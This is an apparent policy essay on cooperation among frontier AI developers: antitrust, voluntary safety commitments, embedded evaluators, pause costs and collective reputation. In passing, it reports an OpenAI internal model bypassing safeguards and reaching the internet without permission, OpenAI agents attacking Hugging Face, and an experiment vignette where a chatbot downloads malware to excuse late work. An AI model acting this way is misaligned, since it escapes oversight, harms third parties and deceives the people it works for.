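Developers with customers in Europe must also consider European law. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, note that breaking the EU's rules on agreements between competitors can bring a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. They examined fourteen forms of cooperation on AI and concluded that careful structuring should avoid serious problems with most of them. One of the fourteen was OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Felstead thinks OpenAI could probably stop competing on its own without breaking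 US law, but assisting would require the other company's consent, which could make the arrangement an illegal agreement.

Six days after Amodei's call for pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company. The Korea Times reports that they claim the executives' public replies were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The claim looks hard to prove on those facts, because US law lets companies react to what their competitors say and do as long as they don't agree on a common course. But a suit can deter companies even if it fails.

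Lawyers disagree about how a real agreement would fare. Clubic reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers weakened their own position by stressing the slowdown, when they could have proposed common safety procedures and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output and help competition.

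Several changes could reduce the risk. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that an existing law applies the rule of reason to joint research projects and limits the damages their members may have to pay, but excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses triggered by specific dangers. Congress could also copy an existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Without new legislation, the government could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that it withdrew in December 2024, or companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

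Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Judging by the headline, the administration replied that the companies wanted protection from competitors. In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before starting work to reassure the public, which is true of work each company can do alone.

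An antitrust exemption would make an agreement legal but wouldn't change the payoffs, so a developer that gains by rushing alone would still have a reason to cheat. A government-enforced legal requirement would remove the antitrust risk and penalise cheating. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about older industries, noting that self-regulation by US nuclear operators is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions.

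### Could safety cooperation become a cartel?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext to build a cartel, according to Clubic. The worry is reasonable whatever the companies' motives. Replacing "cautious" with "charges high prices" and "rushes" with "cuts prices" in the first payoff table would not change the arithmetic. Companies that trust each other to keep a safety agreement can probably also trust each other to keep a price agreement.

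A price war hurts companies but helps their customers, so the law is right to encourage it, whereas a race to skip safety tests can hurt everyone. Cooperation between rivals is therefore easier to defend when it is limited to dangers to the public than when it extends to prices or customers. If the agreement is public, outsiders can check what it covers.

An agreement on safety can also limit how safe products become. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A shared safety standard for AI should set a minimum and leave every developer free to exceed it.

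Newcomers need protection as well. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor can release its model. It also criticises Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, because members get exclusive access to a powerful model. Restricting a dangerous model may be sensible, but the restriction also gives members a commercial advantage. If the criteria were published and applied by someone other than the established companies, a small developer could qualify on the same terms as a large one.

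Some rivals may be outside the agreement. Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the American proposal to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The complaint serves China's interests, but it has some merit, because if a developer outside the agreement rushes, those inside are in the position of the cautious company that gets a payoff of 0.

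A joint slowdown is harder to defend than a shared test, because it harms customers by delaying better models. It is justified only if the danger is serious enough, and companies that would profit from weaker competition are poor judges of whether it is. Felstead's proposed exception would require pauses to be transparent, time-limited and open to review, so the companies could not prolong one just because it suited them.

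## Promises, disclosure and outside checks

Developers that agree to be cautious cannot easily tell from outside whether their rivals are keeping to the agreement, and customers and governments have the same difficulty with all of them. By 2020, many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed its own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements specific enough for evidence to count for or against them. "We ran these tests before release, and an auditor has the logs" would qualify, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague. The paper's suggestions included independent audits, rewards for people who find faults, and more exact measurement of the computing power a project uses.

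Suppose a developer says it tested whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. It can ask outsiders to take its word, because it would lose its reputation if caught lying. It can publish the tests and results so that others can check them. Or it can let an outside party read its internal records and question its staff. A promise gives little assurance if lapses are rarely discovered, and a company that publishes results chooses what to disclose. An outside inspection avoids both problems, but everyone else then has to trust the inspector.

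### Scoring the voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Sixteen companies had signed by the following summer, though xAI was not among them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

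The study measures whether outsiders can tell that a company kept its word, and on weight security they mostly can't. A company that scores zero here may still guard its weights well and say little about how, which would be sensible.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including all five of the developers discussed here, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that would set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.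 The scores are better evidence of the quality of the promises than of whether anyone broke them, since a company could technically meet the Seoul commitment by publishing a weak framework on time.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks a panel of independent experts to grade developers for its *AI Safety Index*. The panel uses public documents and an optional company questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. After the previous edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson objected that the index left out some of the company's safety work. That is probably true, although the company could answer much of the objection by publishing more. The institute also campaigns, and it organised the 2023 open letter that called for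 a six-month pause in training the largest models, so a developer that thinks a pause would be a mistake has some reason to question its grading standard.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause alone

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the core idea was that the company would test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and would not release a model it found too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. The policy also committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe, whatever its rivals did. Other leading developers followed with frameworks of their own.

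Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, but without a significant lead it would no longer be bound to stop.

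Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and that company could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. In 2023, the company had also hoped that governments would by now have turned such policies into rules for everyone, but they mostly had not.

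Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about three months before writing it, sees the change as part of a pattern. He argues that staff who believe Anthropic is likelier than its rivals to do good can justify almost any compromise that keeps it at the frontier. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

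Whether Anthropic's reason is good depends on which game the developers are in. In an assurance game, a promise to be cautious whatever happens is valuable if rivals believe it, because they then do best by being cautious too. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals learn from the same promise only that they can safely rush. Anthropic evidently thought it was in a prisoner's dilemma. But in September it asked the whole industry to slow down, which makes most sense if at least some rivals would reciprocate.

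OpenAI had adopted a similar escape clause ten months earlier. Its April 2025 framework allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first publicly announces the change. Both clauses are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which made no exception for what rivals do.

### Is revising a promise the same as breaking it?

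Safety commitments are useful to outsiders to the extent that they are like promises rather than plans. If a friend promises to drive you to the airport, you probably don't keep a taxi number handy, as you would if she only planned to. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued for treating safety commitments more like plans. He compared them to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a company releases to find problems and improve it. He suggested that critics look less at how rigorous a framework is and more at how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions it listed as open. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral judge of its revisions.

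His argument works well for technical details. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would matter in 2026, and a company that could never change its commitments would make vague ones. The argument is weaker for the pledge to pause, which was valuable only because it would bind Anthropic when the company least wanted to stop. A pledge that the company can revise at that moment offers little more assurance than no pledge.

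I would not call a public revision a breach in the way that secretly ignoring the policy would be,

 a defender of the company might say, and the defender would have a point. Anthropic announced the change, so it deceived nobody about what it would do next. But some people had already acted on the old pledge. Amodei says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for one responsible practice or another, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Someone who turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge can't get that job back. For them a revision has much the same effect as a breach, unless it comes with long notice.

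Anthropic was less open about an earlier change. In 2023 it had promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, and Obsolete reported that it had not fully met that promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company's main list of versions did not mention dropping the promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did. So Anthropic had revised its policy before the promise fell due, but few people relying on the policy would have noticed.

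Companies can also disagree with outsiders about whether the conditions that trigger a promise have been met. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November 2026 that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

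A law can make some of these promises enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with that law, which Mowshowitz sees as a sign that companies will submit one framework to the regulator and use another in practice.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access comparable to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Altman then promised that OpenAI would match it. The heads of xAI and Google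 DeepMind had also welcomed Amodei's call to slow down, but that did not commit their companies to admitting evaluators.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Anthropic said their access was roughly equivalent to that of its own risk-assessment teams. It did not cover customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also said it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

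Anthropic gives other evaluators less information and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a significant say over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. These seem especially important at OpenAI, which dismissed its main technical contact for METR. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, since even a well-meaning developer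 has intellectual property to hide.

Excluding model design could matter a good deal. OpenAI's October dismissals reportedly arose from a dispute over a design that made a model's reasoning harder to see. An evaluator who cannot examine a model's design might notice that its reasoning had become less visible, but would struggle to find out why.

METR published a separate study of Anthropic on 5 November, based on interviews with staff and about eleven weeks of internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly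 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said the study had begun well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and was separate from it.

His reason is plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same one. An evaluator that has seen the hidden material can say whether the redaction is fair, so outsiders depend on METR's judgement and independence.

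METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It does accept free use of the companies' models. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, notes that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI or Anthropic employees and take money from funders concerned with existential risk. Sceptics described many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, which they thought would make METR unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

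There is also some evidence that METR was not captured by Anthropic. METR reported that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and one of METR's researchers said publicly that Anthropic had crossed a threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have put this more gently. But investors may have liked hearing, two weeks before the share sale, that Anthropic's research was going twice as fast, so the finding was not clearly against the company's interests.

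Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, whereas a bank does not pick its government supervisor or decide how long the supervisor stays. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He doubts that six people can keep up with the documents a frontier developer produces, let alone audit the developer. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and watch whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

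### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published late in 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed scores for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. Frontier developers normally keep such scores secret. Pachocki proposed that developers use them to set common limits, and agree not to pass a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI.

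A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over the whole text. Perplexity is e raised to that average.

Suppose a model gives the correct first token of a two-token text a probability of 1/2 and the correct second token 1/8. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69 and 2.08. Their average, the log-perplexity, is about 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

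The table converts OpenAI's approximate figures in the same way, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

These scores show competitors how good a developer's underlying models are and how fast they are improving. Finished products reveal this only roughly. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave rivals a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Zarkesh, who had worked for one of those rivals, says such figures are among the most closely guarded information at frontier developers and calls the disclosure an olive branch.

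Outsiders can't check the figures because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code. Publishing that code would expose trade secrets and let developers train on it, which would spoil the test. OpenAI says little held-out data was available, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

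Comparing scores across companies is harder still, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln(p) add up to 100 for each. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks much better even though it predicts no better. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead, which is the same for every model.

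Microsoft has made one direct comparison, running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison works because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and has access to the data, which Suleyman called a special case. Outsiders can use it to see how Microsoft's model compares with OpenAI's reported scores, but it does not confirm those scores.

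Perplexity also misses much of the progress in AI models. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed almost all of it. Pachocki acknowledges this gap and proposes using other measurements as well. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he named neither a first limit nor a date.

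The disclosure is clearly a better signal than a pledge in one respect, because OpenAI cannot take it back. How much OpenAI gave up by making it is disputed. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the figures can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them, so Anthropic should release its own. But if the figures aren't very sensitive, publishing them was weaker evidence of OpenAI's sincerity. Zarkesh adds that OpenAI may believe limits based on perplexity would suit its competitive position. Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait, because restrictions on what it can say after its share sale last until 14 December.

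Unlike the public, an evaluator such as METR could keep a secret text of its own, run each developer's models on it, and publish comparable scores. Developers wouldn't have to reveal their code, and they couldn't train on the test.

### What the pauses and delays cost

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed safeguards and accessed the internet without permission, according to Business Standard. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position but gave no figure. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

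Even an insincere company would have had good reasons to stop the escaped run. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face in July, and another attack could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. Pausing most of its other capable models is harder to explain by self-interest, although a cautious lawyer might have advised it. Halting GPT-6.1 Astra is probably better evidence of sincerity, since OpenAI gave up early sales of a model it had been about to release. But if the model behaved so badly that it was likely to embarrass OpenAI in front of customers, self-interest would have been enough reason to halt it.

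Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would not begin pretraining its next model until January, although it had planned to begin in November. It wanted the extra time, six weeks or more, to protect its model weights better and improve alignment (making models behave as intended). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

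Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise that by 5%, a six-week delay in selling it would cost about $390 million, and more if customers moved to a rival in the meantime. If Anthropic would not have been ready to start training in November anyway, the delay cost nothing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins.

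One outside reason to believe that Anthropic really moved the date is that it had told investors in its S-1 on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have serious legal consequences. The earlier disclosure also makes the delay less of a new sacrifice than the November headlines suggested. In the same S-1, Anthropic said that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines."

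WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This rise doesn't establish what the delay cost, because the shares had fallen the week before, investors could already have read about the delay, and funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

Protecting a model from theft is weak evidence that a company cares about safety, because a company that cared only about money would also protect its most valuable model. Reassigning staff is stronger evidence. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. An insincere company would be reluctant to reassign so many technical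 staff, its scarcest resource, though it could move them back later.

Anthropic also began testing a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but it may use it for safety and security work. The rule slows progress only slightly. If a new model makes researchers 10% more productive than the previous one did, going without it for 14 days sets research back by about 1.4 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would set research back by six to nine days. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches complains that the company has not said that anyone will check which jobs used the new model.

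METR's staff inside Anthropic could check much of this if their access covers the relevant records. They could look up when pretraining starts and what the new model did during its first two weeks, and ask the reassigned employees what they now work on. Anthropic says it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. An insincere company would be reluctant to wait a few more months while OpenAI trained its next model, especially if METR could confirm that everything else was ready.

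## How one developer's lapse affects the others

OpenAI lost training time because its agents escaped. Its rivals may have lost customers if people lost faith in AI generally, although those rivals had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Or they may have gained customers that OpenAI lost. The outcome depends largely on how well outsiders can tell the developers apart.

### Collective reputation

A collective reputation is the belief outsiders hold about a whole industry when they cannot tell its members apart. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group's reputation as an aggregate of its members' reputations. In the model, outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge the member by the group's past behaviour. They would ignore the group if they could see everything a member did, but members would have no reason to protect the group's good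 name if outsiders could see nothing.

Each frontier developer can earn its own reputation for reliability, but outsiders probably believe much the same about one company's hidden precautions against catastrophe as they do about every other company's.

In a 1993 version of the paper, Tirole showed how a bad collective reputation can outlast the people who caused it. Suppose a hospital can give a developer's model either sensitive or routine work. Sensitive work is worth 10 to the hospital if the developer is careful and −10 if it is careless, while routine work is worth 4 if the developer is careful and 2 if it is careless. If p is the probability that the developer is careful, sensitive work is worth 20p − 10 on average and routine work is worth 2 + 2p. The hospital therefore offers sensitive work only if p is at least 2/3.

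If a hospital thinks only half the industry is careful, it gives even a careful newcomer only routine work. The newcomer then gains less from staying careful, and if it stops, it confirms the hospital's suspicion. In Tirole's model, one bad period can trap a group in this cycle permanently, even after new members have replaced everyone who misbehaved, and one period of strict enforcement doesn't end it.

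Tirole was writing about firms and whole societies, where an individual's record can be hard to look up. There are only five big developers and they are famous, so they are less likely to get stuck this way. A careful but little-known start-up is more at risk.

Companies can also be punished together even when they don't share a reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) notes that regulators often apply one policy to a whole industry because it is easier to administer. The US government once charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not tell which companies had contributed to them.

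### Contagion and the competitive effect

A lapse at one company can raise or lower its rivals' sales. Rivals lose customers when outsiders think less of the whole industry, an effect called contagion. They can also gain customers who leave the company at fault, which is called the competitive effect.

Suppose company A has 40 of a market's 100 customers and loses 20 of them after a lapse. Fifteen go to rivals and five stop using AI. Contagion also makes some of the rivals' original 60 customers stop using AI.

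| Share of their own customers that rivals lose | Lost through contagion | Gained from A | Rivals' net change | Whole industry's net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 15 | +9 | −11 |
| 25% | 15 | 15 | 0 | −20 |
| 30% | 18 | 15 | −3 | −23 |

The rivals break even when they lose 25% of their own customers. Below that level they profit from A's lapse, and above it they have a selfish reason to help A prevent the next one. Company A loses 20 customers in every row, so with contagion at 30%, it bears only part of the loss its carelessness causes, and the rivals bear the rest.

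The rivals will not all do equally well. Suppose company B has 40 of the 60 customers, company C has 20, and each loses 20% of its own. If 12 of the 15 customers leaving A choose B because its model is the closest substitute, and the other 3 choose C, B ends up with 4 more customers than before and C with 1 fewer.

Higher sales at a rival don't rule out contagion either. In the top row of the table, the rivals gain a net 9 customers, after losing 6 because of another developer's lapse.

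The balance depends partly on what a lapse reveals. When the public learned that OpenAI's exit papers put departing employees' shares at risk, they learned something about OpenAI's managers but very little about Google's. When an agent escapes from a test, outsiders have more reason to worry about every developer, because they all build similar agents. Barnett and King also cite research suggesting that a minor incident in a poorly understood technology can cause wider alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people understand trains but take the minor incident as a sign of worse to come. AI fits the description of a poorly understood technology fairly well.

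### Accidents at chemical plants

The best measurements of contagion come from the US chemical industry. On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded to public distrust by creating Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

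Barnett and King collected 92 other accidents between 1980 and 2000 that each injured or killed someone. They looked at 735 firms with chemical operations and measured how far the share prices of those not at fault differed from expected values in the five days after each accident.

| Period | Average loss in share price for other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
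| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | negligible |

A firm lost about 1.4% of its value after an average accident of its own, measured over all three periods. So in the years after Bhopal, another company's accident may have hurt a firm nearly as much as its own. In an industry of ten equally valuable firms, the firm at fault would lose 1.4% and the other nine would lose 1.1% each, so the firm at fault would bear only about an eighth of the total loss. That gives it a weak incentive to spend money on safety.

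These losses are net of any business that investors expected rivals to gain, so contagion must have outweighed the competitive effect. Barnett and King cite earlier studies that also found contagion. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

The chemical results are less certain than they appear in the table. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the 0.3% figure is probably based on a handful of accidents. Something other than Responsible Care could also have reduced contagion after 1989. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal were fading and found no significant sign of it.

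If Responsible Care did reduce contagion, it is not obvious how. Accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry than before, but members were no better protected than non-members from other companies' accidents. Barnett and King think giving people more information reduced contagion. Members gave thousands of plant tours and told local people about the risks, so those people learned less from a later accident. The association also spent millions on advertising.

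The members' plants don't seem to have become cleaner faster than others. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by how dangerous each chemical was and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same business. Members improved more slowly than non-members, although the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme may have raised standards for everyone. But King and Lenox found no evidence that joining it made a company improve faster.

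King and Lenox blame weak enforcement. Companies assessed their own progress with no required outside check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. Heavier polluters were more likely to join, perhaps because membership made them look like everyone else. The study measured emissions rather than accidents, so members may have become safer in ways it missed. Even so, the two studies together are a reason not to judge an AI safety programme by how calm the public is, because an industry can become better at limiting damage to its reputation without its members becoming safer.

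### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies faced a similar problem in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Barnett and King noted in 2008 that US regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since the accident. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and inspect one another's plants. Its first chairman explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

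The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox summarise, judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also punish an operator that ignored the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission carried out an inspection and ordered a shutdown. This is a case study, without the kind of measurement that exists for chemicals, but it fits Askell and colleagues' point that self-regulation works better when a regulator backs it.

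Frontier developers, like the nuclear operators, are few enough to watch each other. But they are more like the chemical companies in how hard they compete, and no American regulator licenses their work as the commission licenses reactors. A joint body could still help by spreading good practice. However, the chemical industry's experience suggests that a body with no power to expose or punish a careless member might do more to protect its members' reputations than to protect the public.

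### Why airlines keep quiet about safety

An airline that advertised its rival's worse crash record might win some passengers, but it would also remind everyone that planes crash. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, since these might make people think of a crash.

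Suppose an airline with 40 of a market's 100 passengers advertises its safety. It attracts 6 passengers from rivals but frightens 10% of its own, or 4, out of flying, so it gains 2 overall. If its rivals respond with similar advertisements, they win back the 6, and the only lasting effect is that some passengers have stopped flying. An airline might gain by being the only one to advertise its safety, but all airlines lose if they all do it. Airlines that expect to compete for decades therefore have a good reason not to advertise safety as long as the others don't.

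Gioino argues that Amodei makes the whole industry look unsafe by constantly linking Anthropic with safety. Her cautionary example is Pan Am, which advertised its security in the 1980s, during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. An attack that deadly would have hurt Pan Am whatever its advertisements said, so the example is weak evidence that advertising its security was a mistake.

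A bigger problem with applying the lesson to AI is that customers have much less regulatory protection. Governments make every airline meet a strict minimum safety standard, so passengers can board a plane without comparing safety records. If AI developers said nothing about safety, buyers would have little basis for choosing a careful one. Many corporate buyers also worry about security before any salesperson mentions it, so talking to them about safety is less likely to frighten them away than to help them choose, as it apparently did for some of Salesforce's customers. The airlines' example is a better argument against frightening advertisements than against publishing test results.

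### Do people blame all AI systems for what one does?

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested this in two online experiments with American participants. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to blame the damage for its late work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

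Reading about the bad chatbot raised the average rating for chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93, and reading about the bad human raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. So in both cases people generalised from one assistant to the others. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs or humans in general.

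| Group rated | After a neutral act by one member | After an immoral act by one member |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The change for humans was too small to distinguish from chance, and this is the double standard in the paper's title. But participants still thought humans in general were more likely than AIs to act immorally, even after reading about the bad AI. They may have changed their minds about AIs more readily because they knew less about them to begin with or saw them as more alike than humans.

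The experiments show contagion between AI systems but didn't test contagion between companies. The story didn't name a developer, so participants couldn't blame one company and spare another. They also answered right after reading about an invented event, and the analysis excluded about 18% of the people recruited because they mistook a human assistant for an AI or the reverse. Manoli and colleagues describe earlier work by Longoni and colleagues that has similar limits. In 13 experiments with over 3,000 participants, an algorithm's mistake in running a welfare programme lowered people's opinion of other algorithms more than an official's mistake lowered their opinion of other officials.

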